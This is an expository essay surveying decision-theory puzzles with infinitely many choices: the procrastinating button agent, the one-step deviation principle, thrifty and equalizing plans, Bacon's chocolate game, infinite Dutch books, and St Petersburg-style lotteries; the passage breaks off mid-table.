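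Standard set theory doesn't include that axiom. An agent that reasons in standard set theory can't prove that its later version will reason correctly, so it can't justify waiting and presses the button. But it also can't justify obviously harmless changes to its own program. Fallenstein and Soares discuss a compromise in which each version trusts only a successor with weaker axioms. If the agent starts seven levels up, it can hand the task on seven times before it must press the button.

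They don't think the problem is limited to formal proof. A system that uses probabilities instead of proofs has almost the same problem, because the argument only requires an agent to trust its successor enough. Still, the button provides weaker evidence than Fred's case does against blaming the missing maximum. It shows that an agent with a best plan available can lose everything by predicting its own behaviour badly, but bad predictions can do harm in finite problems too.

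### When checking single changes is enough

Mathematicians and economists routinely solve problems with infinitely many decisions by looking at one decision at a time. They rely on the one-step deviation principle, according to which a plan is best from every point onwards if the agent can never improve it by changing one decision and then returning to the plan. Ray's *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle* traces the principle to work by David Blackwell in 1965.

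The principle always holds when the number of decisions is limited. For infinitely many decisions, the usual proofs assume continuity at infinity, a condition that the economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole formulated for games. It requires that two plans have almost the same utility if they agree for long enough.

To see why this helps, suppose that no single change improves a plan, but that some other plan is better by an amount δ, perhaps because it differs at infinitely many decisions. The agent could follow the other plan for a long time and then return to the original. By continuity at infinity, she loses less than δ if she returns late enough, so this shortened change is still an improvement, and it alters only finitely many decisions. Now take the last altered decision. If altering it improves the plan from that point on, this contradicts the assumption. If not, the agent can undo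 it without loss and move to the one before. She can't undo all the alterations this way, because together they are an improvement, so at least one of them must help by itself. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) cuts off infinite changes in the same way to prove a result about a discounted game.

A baker who discounts the future gives a harmless example. She earns 1 unit a day with her old oven. On any day she can close the shop to install a better one, earning nothing that day and 2 units on every later day. Each day counts for 0.9 times as much as the day before. If she installs the oven today, her plan is worth

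0.9 × 2/(1 − 0.9) = 18

If she waits one day and installs it tomorrow, she gets 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2, which is less. The comparison is the same on every later day when she still has the old oven. By the one-step deviation principle, this one comparison is enough to establish that installing the oven at the first opportunity is at least as good as any of the infinitely many other plans, including never installing it, which is worth only 10.

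Discounting helps with the button too. If a press is worth 1 now, 0.9 at the next step and 0.81 at the step after, waiting is worse than pressing now, even when the agent knows that the button will get pressed eventually. Fallenstein and Soares also use discounting in a more promising repair than their seven levels of trust. Each version trusts the next only about claims that a finite series of events could refute. This excludes "the button will eventually get pressed", because the press might always come later. Discounting makes "this act is at least as good as that one" refutable in this way, because after enough steps the remaining rewards are too small to reverse a difference.

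*Coalgebraic Analysis of Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Infinite Games without Discounting* (2012) remarks that the standard proofs assume continuity so strong that it amounts to discounting beyond some horizon. *Dynamic Programming for Pure-Strategy Subgame Perfection in an Arbitrary Game* (2023) explains that weaker conditions can be enough. The argument above uses only half of continuity. It requires that utility not jump up in the limit, because the shortened changes must be worth nearly as much as the full change. A jump down doesn't affect the argument, but it can leave the agent with no best plan, as the compactness theorem showed.

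These two kinds of jump separate the puzzles.

| Case | Is there a best plan? | Plans that no single change improves |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's offer of rising sums | no | none |
| Satan's Apple, piece by piece | no | only taking every piece |
| Banknotes, if the trades never stop | yes | all |
| Fred | yes | all |
| The button | yes | only plans that lead to a press |
| The baker | yes | only installing the oven at the first opportunity |

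Fred wins nothing if he says "1" any finite number of times, even a million, and then "0" for ever, but his utility jumps up if he says "1" for ever, because he then wins. Checking single changes therefore fails to expose his bad plans. The check also fails for the debtor with the coin. Her plan to pay at once passes, although tossing until she gets heads is best.

With the button, utility jumps down but never up. If a plan leads the agent to press, it does so at some particular step, and what it would do after that step doesn't matter. So the test works, and it correctly rejects waiting for ever, because pressing at any step would be better. The agent fails because it applies the test with false beliefs about its later choices.

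### Preserving value and collecting it

In their 1965 book on gambling problems, *How to Gamble If You Must*, Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage showed how to identify best plans without assuming continuity at infinity. Sudderth's *On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies* (1972) restated their method within standard probability theory and extended it to near-best plans.

At every point in a problem, the agent's position has a value, which is the supremum of the expected utilities of the plans still open to her. Call the value at the start V, and assume it is finite. As she follows a plan, the expected value of her position may fall, but it can't rise, because anything she could achieve later was already open to her at the start. Let L be the limit it approaches, and let U be the plan's actual expected utility. The amount by which the plan falls short of the supremum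 is then

V − U = (V − L) + (L − U)

Here V − L is the value she loses by closing off better possibilities, and L − U is the value she keeps within reach but never collects. Neither can be negative, so a plan is best exactly when both are zero. Dubins and Savage call a plan thrifty if V = L and equalizing if L = U. The notes *Thirfty and equalizing policies* (2023) describe a thrifty plan as one that makes no "immediate, irremediable mistakes".

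Fred's plan of always saying "0" is thrifty. He can still win the prize however many "0"s he has said, so the value of his position stays at 1. But he never wins the prize, so L − U is 1. The trader who always takes the larger profit and the agent who never presses the button fail in the same way. At every trade, the trader could still switch to single bills.

The conditions also explain what goes wrong without a maximum. Every plan in Yudkowsky's offer fails one condition or the other. An agent who collects on day 3 gets 7/8 of a unit and loses 1/8 by stopping too early. If she never collects, she never rules out a better outcome, but she forfeits the whole unit. Fred has plans that meet both conditions, such as always saying "1", but choosing well at each step guarantees only thrift.

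In many ordinary problems, every plan meets the second condition. With discounting and bounded daily rewards, what the baker can still earn after t days is worth at most 0.9ᵗ × 20 today. This bound shrinks to zero, so the value left uncollected does too under any plan, and she only has to avoid mistakes. *Martingale approach to stochastic differential games of control and stopping* (2008) also studies a problem in which every strategy is equalizing and only thrift matters.

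Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009), in *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction*, study a problem much closer to the button. A controller tries to bring a system to a target before it reaches a forbidden region, as when an aircraft must reach its destination without colliding. They prove that she has a best plan, which she can find by choosing at each point an act that keeps her chance of success as high as possible. But they assume that, whatever she does, the system eventually reaches either the target or the forbidden region. This is true of an aircraft, which can't circle for ever because it runs out of fuel, but not of the agent with the button, which can wait for ever without succeeding or failing, even though waiting always keeps its chance of success at 1.

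These guarantees can fail without discounting. Peerzada (2024), in *Positive Dynamic Programming*, discusses an example by Blackwell showing that his results for discounted problems don't generally extend to problems with undiscounted rewards that are never negative. A best plan may not exist even when the agent has finitely many possible situations and acts at each step. Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues (2026) consider an agent who gives no weight to the rewards from any finite number of steps, much as no finite number of Fred's answers affects his prize. Earlier results by Abraham Neyman imply that such an agent has a best plan if her weighting satisfies a principle about the time value of money, but Flesch and colleagues construct a weighting for which no plan is best.

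### What a maximum guarantees

If some plan is best, an agent who can choose her whole plan at once, or bind herself to one, can choose a best plan. Fred would announce "1" for every occasion, and the banknote trader would commit to taking single bills. Choosing a whole plan helps Eve less, because she has no best plan to choose. So the missing maximum does explain the problem for agents who choose whole plans.

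If some plan is best, dominance reasoning also cannot lead to disaster. As with the party outfit, a best plan must include every dominant act, so an agent who has a dominant act at each decision and always takes it follows the best plan.

To see this, suppose Fred earns an extra 1/2ⁿ units for saying "1" on occasion n. Saying "1" is now dominant, and doing so every time wins him the prize and every bonus. If the bonus is for saying "0" instead, he is in the same position as Eve. Saying "0" is dominant, but always saying it loses him the prize, and he no longer has a best plan. He must say "1" infinitely often to win, but he can always earn another bonus, and still win, by changing one of those "1"s to a "0".

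An agent who has a best plan but chooses one step at a time can still miss it if her options tie or if the better act depends on what she will do later. Both can happen in finite problems too. Ties are common in everyday choices, and the person in casual clothes couldn't reach the best outfit by changing one item at a time. But in a finite series with a known end, backward induction leads the agent to a best plan however she settles ties. Suppose Fred had only 100 occasions and needed ten "1"s to win. He could say "0" ninety times without losing anything, but he would then have a reason to say "1" on each of the last ten.

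## A chocolate for each correct answer: a series of choices with no first one

Andrew Bacon's *A paradox for supertask decision makers* (2011) describes a game with a last decision but no first one. For every positive whole number n, Alice says "0" or "1" at 1/n hours past noon. Round 1 is at one o'clock, round 2 at half past twelve, round 3 at twenty past twelve, and so on back towards noon. Infinitely many rounds therefore come before any given one. Alice earns a chocolate for each correct answer. The correct answer is "1" if she has said only "0" so far, and "0" if she has already said "1".

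Any single round is easy, because exactly one answer is correct whatever she has said before, and she only has to remember whether she has ever said "1" to know which it is. She can also win every chocolate from that round on by following the rule, since only finitely many rounds remain.

But she can't be right at every round. Suppose she is, and that she says "1" at round 5. Then she must have said "0" at every earlier round, including round 6, which comes just before round 5. But her "0" at round 6 was wrong, because she had said only "0" before that round too. The same argument works for any other round, so if she is always right, she never says "1". But then she has said only "0" before every round, so all her answers are wrong.

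### Why every plan can be improved

Bacon's conclusions are about what rationality requires. The following ranking of Alice's plans is a further analysis of the puzzle, not one of his conclusions. Suppose Alice always prefers one more chocolate if she can keep the rest. Let the chocolate at round n be worth 1/2ⁿ units, like piece n of Eve's apple.

If Alice says "1" at infinitely many rounds, then before every round she has already said "1", because only finitely many rounds are still to come. The correct answer is therefore always "0", and she is wrong exactly when she says "1". Changing one "1" to "0" wins her another chocolate without losing her any, because infinitely many "1"s remain and "0" is still correct at every round.

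Now suppose she says "1" only finitely many times, the first at round 5. That answer is correct, but she should also have said "1" at rounds 6, 7, 8 and so on, where she said "0". She wins at most the last five chocolates. She would do better to say "1" at rounds 6, 8, 10 and so on, and "0" at all the others. This wins the last five chocolates as well as those at rounds 7, 9, 11 and so on. If she never says "1", she wins nothing, and even saying "1" only at the last round would be better.

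| Alice's answers | Rounds she gets right | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| always "0" | none | 0 |
| always "1" | none | 0 |
| "1" at even-numbered rounds, "0" at odd ones | all odd-numbered rounds | 2/3 |
| "1" at round 3 only | 1 to 3 | 7/8 |
| "1" at every round before round 10, then "0" | 1 to 10 | 1023/1024 |

So every plan misses infinitely many chocolates, and every plan can be improved. A shorter proof also shows that no plan is best. If a plan gives a wrong answer at round n, Alice can keep its earlier answers and follow the rule from round n onwards. She then wins every remaining chocolate, including the one the original plan missed at round n. Every plan contains a mistake, so every plan can be improved in this way.

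Utility stays between 0 and 1, and each decision has two options and one small prize. Alice can get as close as she likes to the supremum of 1. The problem is again that utility drops in the limit. With only N rounds, the best plan is to say "1" first and "0" after that, which wins every chocolate. As N grows, the first "1" moves back towards noon, and the best plans converge on always saying "0", which wins no chocolates.

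This analysis assumes that Alice cares about each chocolate. If she cared only about how many she got, alternating between "1" and "0" would be as good as any other plan, since it wins infinitely many. But one more chocolate would then make no difference to her, and she would have no reason to insist on being right in every round.

### Two players who can both win

Bacon's other puzzle, which can be played at the same times, is a game in which Alice and Bob both have winning strategies. In each round, Alice says "0" or "1" and then Bob does. She wins the round if their answers match, and he wins if they differ. Bob can win every round by saying the opposite of what Alice has just said.

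In advance, Alice sorts all infinite sequences of 0s and 1s into classes, putting two sequences in the same class if they differ at only finitely many places, and picks one representative from each class. By round n, she has heard all of Bob's answers except the last n, so she can identify the class his whole sequence will belong to. She says the nth digit of that class's representative. Bob's sequence will differ from the representative at only finitely many rounds, so she wins all the others.

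In any given round, both players can follow their strategies. If they did so in every round, Bob would win every round and Alice would win all but finitely many, which is impossible. So between them, they must depart from their strategies infinitely often.

Alice needs the axiom of choice to pick her representatives. The axiom guarantees that a selection with one member from each class exists, but gives no way of finding one. *A probabilistic look at the infinite hat-guessing game* (Eldredge, 2025) traces the idea to a problem that Fred Galvin set in 1966. It also discusses a related game in which infinitely many players guess the colours of their own hats. The players can use the axiom of choice to guarantee that all but finitely many of them guess correctly. No strategy can put a fixed limit on the number of mistakes, though the first published solution to Galvin's problem stated a limit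 of one.

Weaker axioms, such as dependent choice, are not enough. Dependent choice allows a series of choices made one after another, and it is sufficient for most of analysis and probability theory. Eldredge explains that standard set theory with dependent choice in place of the full axiom cannot prove that the hat strategy exists, assuming that set theory is consistent. The same is true of a strategy for Alice, because the hat players could use any strategy that worked for her. No one can write such a strategy out explicitly either. If Bob tossed a fair coin for each answer, Alice would, with probability one, lose infinitely many rounds under any strategy regular enough for probability theory to apply to it.

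MIT OpenCourseWare's *Omega-sequence Paradoxes (Part II)* presents a version with hats, called "Bacon's Problem". Each prisoner in an infinite line sees only the hats in front, and the prisoners must agree on a strategy that saves all but finitely many of them. This version leads to no contradiction because the hats stay the same whatever the prisoners guess, whereas Bob answers after hearing Alice.

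The chocolate game is the stronger of Bacon's two puzzles. The rule for winning chocolates can be stated in two sentences and doesn't need the axiom of choice, so it avoids the doubt about whether Alice can follow a strategy that nobody could explain to her. The game also has only one player, so nobody else's choices interfere with hers.

### Requirements that cannot all be met

According to Bacon, rationality may require Alice to answer correctly at each round, but it seems that it can't require her to answer correctly at all of them. This is a counterexample to the deontic Barcan formula, a principle in the logic of obligation. Applied to Alice, the formula implies that if, for each round, she ought to answer correctly at that round, then she ought to answer correctly at all of them.

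Philosophers already had reasons to doubt that we can always combine obligations. For example, someone might promise the same evening to two friends. Beirlaen (2011) writes in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* that Bernard Williams allowed for such conflicts by rejecting the rule that if you ought to do A and ought to do B, you ought to do both. Beirlaen considers this too crude because it rejects every use of the rule.

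Alice's requirements conflict in a stranger way than the two promises do. She can meet any finite number of them together, and even infinitely many if she leaves out infinitely many others, by saying "0" at the rounds she wants to get right and "1" at the rest. Logicians say that compactness fails when every finite part of a set of statements is consistent but the whole set is not. Forster (2004), in *The Significance of Yablo's Paradox without Self-Reference*, finds the same failure in one way of formalising a paradox by Stephen Yablo. In *Paradox without Self-Reference*, Yablo imagines an infinite list of sentences, each stating that all the later ones are untrue. No assignment of truth and falsity fits them all, for the same reason that no plan wins every chocolate.

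A more cautious principle lets us combine two obligations only if we can meet both. Boylan (2023), in *Putting oughts together*, defends one such principle, Consistent Agglomeration, for the "ought" of obligation. Applied repeatedly, it implies that Alice ought to be right at all of the last million rounds, which she can be. It never implies that she ought to be right at every round, because a finite number of applications covers only finitely many rounds.

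Extending this principle to infinite sets of obligations would be risky. Alice can be right at all the odd-numbered rounds or at all the even-numbered ones, but not both. Because she can do each, the extended principle would imply that she ought to do each, so she would have two conflicting obligations, like the person with two promises.

### Whether Alice can have every disposition

Bacon's other moral is about dispositions. We might think of an ideally rational agent as one disposed to choose correctly in any situation she meets. Alice could be disposed to answer correctly in any round she reaches, but this would not ensure that she could answer correctly in every round.

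Caie, in *Benardete's Paradox and the Logic of Counterfactuals*, gives a reason to doubt that she could have all these dispositions at once. In José Benardete's story, a man sets out while infinitely many gods wait to stop him. Each god will throw up a wall if the man gets past a certain point, and there are such points arbitrarily close to where he starts. Caie concludes that it can't be true that every god would succeed if called upon, although it seems to be. If the man got any distance at all, he would already have passed infinitely many places where a god should have stopped him, so some god would have failed.

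Caie compares this to a quiz in which Joshua would be right if he answered, and so would Aparna. It can't then also be true that, if either answered, at least one of them would be wrong. To extend this to infinitely many gods, Caie uses the Limit Assumption, which says that among the possible situations in which a supposition is true, some are closest to the actual one. Robert Stalnaker accepts this assumption, while David Lewis rejects it, allowing that there may be closer and closer situations without end.

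The argument applies to Alice too. If she played any round, she would already have been wrong at some earlier one, so it can't be true of every round that she would be right if she played it. If she does play, she is wrong at some round she plays, so we don't need the Limit Assumption. So if being disposed to answer correctly at a round means that she would do so if she played it, she can't have that disposition for every round. Bacon's moral still holds if dispositions can fail to manifest, as when a fragile glass doesn't break because someone has wrapped it in foam.

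### Whether "ought" implies "can"

The moral about requirements is compatible with the principle that we ought to do only what we can do. At each round Alice can give the correct answer, so the principle doesn't cancel any of her separate requirements. It only rules out a requirement to be right at every round, and Bacon rejects that requirement too.

To drop some of the separate requirements, we would need a stronger principle, that requirements can't all hold unless they can all be met. This assumes what Bacon denies. It also doesn't tell us which requirements to drop. Dropping a million would not be enough, because Alice still couldn't answer correctly in all the remaining rounds. We would have to drop infinitely many, and in each of those rounds she would still know which answer wins a chocolate and have no reason to give the other. It seems better to accept that each requirement holds.

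Another dispute concerns people who make themselves unable to do what they ought to do. Vranas (2007) opens with a student who went to the movies instead of writing a paper and now argues that he has no obligation to hand it in, because he can't. His professor objects that this would let people escape obligations by making themselves unable to meet them. That objection doesn't apply to Alice. The student could have written the paper the night before, but Alice never had a perfect record, because by any round she reaches she has already made infinitely many mistakes, with no first one.

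Someone who accepts norms for whole sequences could require her to follow a near-best plan instead, such as saying "1" until round 10 and "0" from then on. But she would then have to give infinitely many answers she knew were wrong.

### How much depends on having no first round

If the rounds took place at one o'clock, two o'clock and so on for ever, Alice would still face infinitely many decisions, but she could win every chocolate by saying "1" in the first round and "0" in all the others. Shackel proves the general result in *The Form of the Benardete Dichotomy*. Suppose that something happens at each point in a series if and only if it has happened at no earlier point. If the series has a first point, it happens there and never again, but if there is no first point, the condition is contradictory.

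Shackel finds this contradiction in Benardete's story and in many later variants, and holds that it alone makes them impossible. Schmid and Malpass, in *Benardete Paradoxes, Causal Finitism, and the Unsatisfiable Pair Diagnosis*, defend this diagnosis against causal finitism, the view that nothing can have infinitely many causes. Causal finitism would rule out Alice's game, since which answer is correct depends on infinitely many earlier answers. But Schmid and Malpass argue that the view plausibly also commits us to a finite past and discrete time.

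That diagnosis doesn't resolve Bacon's puzzle. Benardete's gods are supposed to act on their intentions without fail, so his story is contradictory if nothing else can stop the man. Bacon stipulates only which answers win chocolates, so Alice can play without contradiction by getting some answers wrong, and we can still ask what she ought to have done.

If there were a first round, a rule for how to answer after any series of earlier answers would determine everything Alice does. Without a first round, several plans may obey the same rule, or none may. Both "always 0" and "always 1" obey the rule "say 1 if you have said 1 before, and otherwise say 0", while no plan obeys the rule for winning chocolates. Rapsch (2025), in *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability*, shows that for games described by players' actions over time, the theory is well-posed only if time is essentially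 well-ordered. Time is well-ordered if every non-empty set of moments has an earliest member, and the set of all Alice's rounds has none.

The game can have a first round and still have no best plan if each prize depends on later answers instead of earlier ones. Suppose Alice answers at one o'clock, two o'clock and so on, and the correct answer is "1" if she will say only "0" afterwards, and "0" otherwise. This has the same structure as Yablo's list of sentences. If she values the chocolates as before, her plans have the same utilities as in Bacon's game, so there is still no best one. But she can no longer tell which answer is correct by remembering what she has said, and rationality can hardly require her to give the correct answer when she doesn't know what it is. Bacon's conflict between requirements therefore depends on having no first round, but the lack of a best plan does not.

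## Infinitely many favourable bets, and how they differ from the St Petersburg game

Alice and Eve know exactly what each of their plans would bring, and their utilities are bounded. The philosopher Vann McGee's *An airtight Dutch book* (1999) describes a puzzle in which the outcome depends on chance and the stakes grow without limit. The puzzle involves an endless list of bets on a single coin. Each bet is favourable, but together they form what philosophers call a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

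In Arntzenius and colleagues' version, Ivan, a stranger in St Petersburg, offers the bets to Bill Gates. Ivan will toss a fair coin until it lands tails. Bill may take any of the bets, and each dollar is worth one unit of utility to him.

| Bet | Bill loses | Bill wins | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $9 if it first comes on toss 2 | $0.25 |
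| 3 | $10 if tails first comes on toss 2 | $21 if it first comes on toss 3 | $0.125 |
| 4 | $22 if tails first comes on toss 3 | $45 if it first comes on toss 4 | $0.0625 |

In all other cases a bet is void. For each further bet on the list, the loss is double the previous loss plus $2, and the win is double the previous win plus $3. Bill loses bet 1 only if the coin lands heads for ever, which has probability zero. In every later bet, he is half as likely to win as to lose, but he stands to win more than twice as much as he stands to lose.

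So Bill takes all the bets. If tails first comes on toss 2, he wins $9 on bet 2 and loses $10 on bet 3. If it first comes on toss 3, he wins $21 and loses $22. Whichever toss first lands tails, the next bet loses him a dollar more than he wins, and if tails never comes, he loses a dollar on bet 1. Bill is therefore certain to lose a dollar overall, and Ivan asks for it without tossing the coin.

If Bill stops after N bets, nothing cancels his last win. The first N bets together are worth

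1.5 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … + 1/2ᴺ = 2 − 1/2ᴺ

With the first ten bets, he loses $1 with probability 511/512, breaks even with probability 1/1024 and wins $3,069 with probability 1/1024. Adding the eleventh replaces the $3,069 win with a $1 loss, but gives him a 1/2048 chance of winning $6,141. Each added bet is a slight improvement, but someone who takes them all has no chance of winning.

### Adding up by bet or by toss

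The expected values of the separate bets add up to 2, but the expected value of taking them all is −1. We can see how this happens by multiplying each win and loss by its probability and arranging the results in a table by bet and by the toss on which tails first comes up.

| | Toss 1 | Toss 2 | Toss 3 | Toss 4 | Total for the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 1.5 | | | | 1.5 |
| Bet 2 | −2 | 2.25 | | | 0.25 |
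| Bet 3 | | −2.5 | 2.625 | | 0.125 |
| Bet 4 | | | −2.75 | 2.8125 | 0.0625 |
| All bets together | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.125 | −0.0625 | |

The totals in the last column add up to 2, and those in the bottom row to −1. (The −0.0625 includes a loss on bet 5.) The bottom row gives the right answer for someone who takes every bet, because tails first comes up on one particular toss and Bill then settles all his bets on that toss. The order of addition wouldn't matter if the absolute values of the entries had a finite sum. Here those values approach 3, so their sum is infinite.

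Even when the bets are divided into two groups, a group's value can depend on how it is added up. Added bet by bet, the odd-numbered bets are worth 5/3 and the even-numbered ones 1/3. But added toss by toss, the odd-numbered bets give 1.5 − 2.5 + 2.625 − 2.875 + …, which never settles on a value, so Arntzenius and colleagues say that this group has no expected value. In the comments on *Trust in Bayes*, Yudkowsky complained of a similar result for slightly different bets. Neel Krishnaswami replied that reordering such a series can change its sum, so nobody can split it in two and assume that the parts will add up to the original sum.

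Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, explains this using limits. However the coin lands, Bill's payoff from the first N bets settles at −1 as N grows, while the expected value of those bets approaches 2. The player who tossed a coin for growing prizes was in the same position, because her expected value also came from an ever larger prize with an ever smaller chance. The dominated convergence theorem rules out such a gap when the payoffs at every stage stay within one fixed bound. In McGee's original version, which Lopez-Wild reproduces, the wins are 3, 12, 32, 80 and so on, and each bet has an expected value of exactly 1. The expected value of the first N bets is therefore N, which grows without bound.

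In Ivan's version, the expected value of a finite set of bets is the sum of the bets' expected values, which is always less than 2. If Bill takes all but finitely many bets, his expected loss is $1 plus the expected value of the bets he omits. If he takes infinitely many and omits infinitely many, his plan has no expected value. So among the plans that have an expected value, the supremum is 2 and no plan reaches it. Arntzenius and colleagues do not consider it a problem to leave the other plans unranked.

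Arntzenius and colleagues use the case against a common argument that anyone exposed to a Dutch book is irrational. The argument assumes that anyone who finds each bet favourable is committed to finding the whole collection favourable. Satan's Apple refutes the same principle for deals without chance, and they see no reason to expect it to hold for bets. On their view, infinite Dutch books don't reveal a fault in the person who accepts the bets, though finite ones still may.

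One could object that Bill's final position is unclear because too much money changes hands. Easwaran makes this objection to Dutch books in which the agent spends an infinite amount buying bets and receives an infinite amount from selling them. The objection has less force against Ivan's bets, because Bill pays nothing in advance and he and Ivan settle exactly two bets when tails comes up.

### A gamble every day

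A single coin decides all of Bill's bets, and each win brings a larger loss on the next bet. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2022) describes a gamble without this connection in *Expected utility maximization*. On day n, a player can give up half a unit of utility for a 1/2ⁿ chance of winning 2ⁿ units. Her expected winnings are 1 unit a day, so each day's gamble has an expected net gain of half a unit. She can play every day for ever.

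Her chances of winning have a finite sum, so by the first Borel–Cantelli lemma she wins only finitely often, with probability one, but she pays half a unit every day. On average she wins once. If the gambles are independent, she has about a 29 per cent chance of never winning.

Pruss points out that, with probability one, there is a day after which the player never wins again. Within finitely many more days, she will have paid out more than she ever won, and after that she only falls further behind. This answers the possible objection that the puzzle is only about adding up infinitely many payments, since no infinite total is needed to show that she loses.

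Pruss thinks the endless game should also make us more comfortable about refusing to play on in a finite one. Suppose the game lasts 200 days and 100 have passed. Playing on is worth 50 units in expectation, but the player's chance of winning anything is less than 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, and if she wins nothing she loses 50 units. Many people would refuse, but the endless game gives them no further reason to. When there is a last day, playing every day has the greatest expected utility, just as Donald should stay in Hell until the deadline if there is one. These people object to letting a tiny chance of an enormous prize decide the matter, and they could object to a single gamble for the same reason.

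The mirror image of the game is just as much of a problem for expected-utility maximisation. On day n, the player receives half a unit for certain and runs a 1/2ⁿ chance of losing 2ⁿ units. Each day's deal is unfavourable, so an expected-utility maximiser should turn it down. But if she accepts every day, then with probability one her total losses are finite while her total gains grow without limit.

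In a later post, Pruss (2022), in *A principle about infinite sequences of decisions*, formulates a principle to which his gamble is a counterexample. According to the principle, you should maximise utility at each step if

1. you choose each time from finitely many betting portfolios, fixed in advance
2. the events that settle one choice are independent of all other events and decisions
3. the overall outcome is simply the sum of the separate outcomes
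4. each portfolio has a well-defined utility

Satan's Apple doesn't violate this principle. The penalty for taking infinitely many pieces isn't attached to any single piece, so Eve's outcome isn't a sum of separate outcomes. Bill's bets don't violate it either, because they all depend on the same coin. In the daily gamble, each day's result is independent of the others, and the player's overall outcome is just the sum of the daily outcomes.

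Pruss suspects that this matters but admits that he can't say exactly why, and that a principle with so many conditions may look ad hoc. One reason to take it seriously is that independence normally protects a gambler. Over a long series of small, favourable, independent bets, her average result tends towards the average expected value, and she comes out ahead. A commenter on Pruss's first post points out that the theorems behind this exclude series in which one gamble can outweigh the rest. Here each prize is slightly larger than all the earlier prizes combined. But the prizes don't need to double. According to Pruss, it is enough if the nth prize is n(log n)² and the chance of winning it is one divided by that amount.

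### One ticket, one decision

The St Petersburg game has the same growing prizes but involves only one gamble and one decision. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays the player 2ⁿ units if that happens on the nth toss. As in the lottery that the niece considered for her cheque, each possible number of tosses adds 1 unit to the expected value, which is therefore infinite although every prize is finite. The player has to decide whether to buy a ticket at a stated price, and buying is the best option at any finite price. It is hard to accept that she should pay any finite price, however high, for a ticket that brings her 4 units or less three times out of four.

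Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, argue that a ticket to the St Petersburg game has no fair value, not even an infinite one. They imagine Lin, who values each dollar equally and maximises expected value in finite gambles. If the game paid nothing after the nth toss, a ticket would be worth n dollars to her. The full game pays at least as much however the coin lands, and sometimes more, so a ticket to it is worth more than n dollars for every n. But it is worth less than anything that is better than every finite sum. If Lin had true love, for example, and valued it above any sum of money, she would be foolish to swap it for a ticket that is certain to pay only a finite sum. Introducing a new kind of infinite number would therefore not give the ticket a fair value. Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, propose a decision theory with such numbers, but they restrict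 it to finitely many states.

Following her preferences can also lose Lin money in only two decisions. She has a ticket, A, for a game that nobody has played yet. A stranger in Long Beach offers her $100 and B, a ticket for an identical game with another coin, in exchange for A. The journey costs $50. Lin prefers B plus a net $50 to A, so she goes. On the doorstep, she reads that B's coin first landed heads on the fourth toss, which makes B worth $16. A is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer.

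Lin would have done the same whatever B had paid, since any payout would have been finite. Staying at home would have left her exactly $50 better off. A more cautious Lin could foresee this and stay at home, but Russell and Isaacs describe a second case. This time the stranger plans to visit her, tell her what A paid, and then offer her B in exchange for A and $100. She knows she will accept, because any finite result for A will disappoint her. Before she hears the result, she prefers A minus $50 to B minus $100, so she pays $50 to prevent the meeting. She would have done better to meet the stranger and keep A.

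### The Countable Sure Thing Principle

Russell and Isaacs trace both losses to one principle, which they call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. It applies when the possibilities are divided into finitely or infinitely many cases, each with a positive probability. If one option is at least as good as another in every case, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better in some case, it is better overall. The statistician Leonard Savage's Sure Thing Principle, which is central to orthodox decision theory, is the same claim restricted to finitely many cases.

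Lin can't satisfy the infinite version of the principle. If we divide the possibilities by what A pays, A pays a finite sum in every case, so she prefers B, whose payoff is still uncertain. By the principle, she should then prefer B overall. But if we divide the possibilities by what B pays, the same reasoning requires her to prefer A.

Lin could keep Savage's principle and reject the infinite one, but Russell and Isaacs argue that the main reasons for Savage's principle support the infinite one equally well. Someone who violates either principle can foresee that new information will make her regret her plan, will sometimes pay to avoid information, and will reject good advice. Suppose a friend who shares all Lin's beliefs and values has seen B's result but may tell her only what to do. Whatever the result, he will advise her to keep A. Yet before she sets out for Long Beach, she would rather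 commit to the swap than let him decide.

Lin's case is much harder for Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne's approach than Ivan's bets are. They defend Bill by arguing that he has no best set of bets, so he can't be at fault merely for choosing one he could have improved. Russell and Isaacs accept this defence for McGee's puzzle. But Lin chose a plan that was certain to turn out worse than staying at home, and no available plan was certain to beat staying at home.

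Arntzenius and colleagues give a different reply for a case like Lin's. Two lottery tickets, A and B, have related values. For example, if you know that A is worth $4, B is worth $8 with probability 3/7 and $2 with probability 4/7, for an average of about $4.57. The same holds with the tickets reversed, and for every value above $1. You learn A's value and may pay a cent to receive the difference between B and A. Somebody then erases your memory of A's value, tells you B's, and offers the opposite exchange for another cent. Each exchange looks profitable when you make it, but the two cancel out and leave you two cents poorer. Arntzenius and colleagues find no error in either decision and blame the loss on your inability to bind yourself.

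Russell and Isaacs object that this reply has nothing to do with infinity. If a foreseeable loss is excusable here because each step was blameless, then so are the losses of people who violate Savage's principle in finite problems, which decision theorists usually treat as a sign of irrationality. This seems right. Anyone who thinks that only single decisions can be irrational can excuse Lin, but must then give up one of the best arguments for the orthodox theory Lin is trying to follow.

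### A lottery better than itself

Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, derives a similar contradiction from three conditions, without assuming that the agent has a utility function, or even that her preferences are complete or transitive. First, she never prefers A to B while also preferring B to A. Second, there is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. Third, improving every part of a lottery improves the lottery, even when it has infinitely many parts.

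Suppose a lottery pays 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, 9 with probability 1/16, and so on, with each further prize three times as large as the last and half as likely. Now suppose we replace each prize with a fair coin toss between nothing and the next prize up.

| Original prize | Its probability | Replacement | Average value of the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
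| 0 | 1/2 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0 or 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0 or 9 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 1/16 | 0 or 27 | 13.5 |

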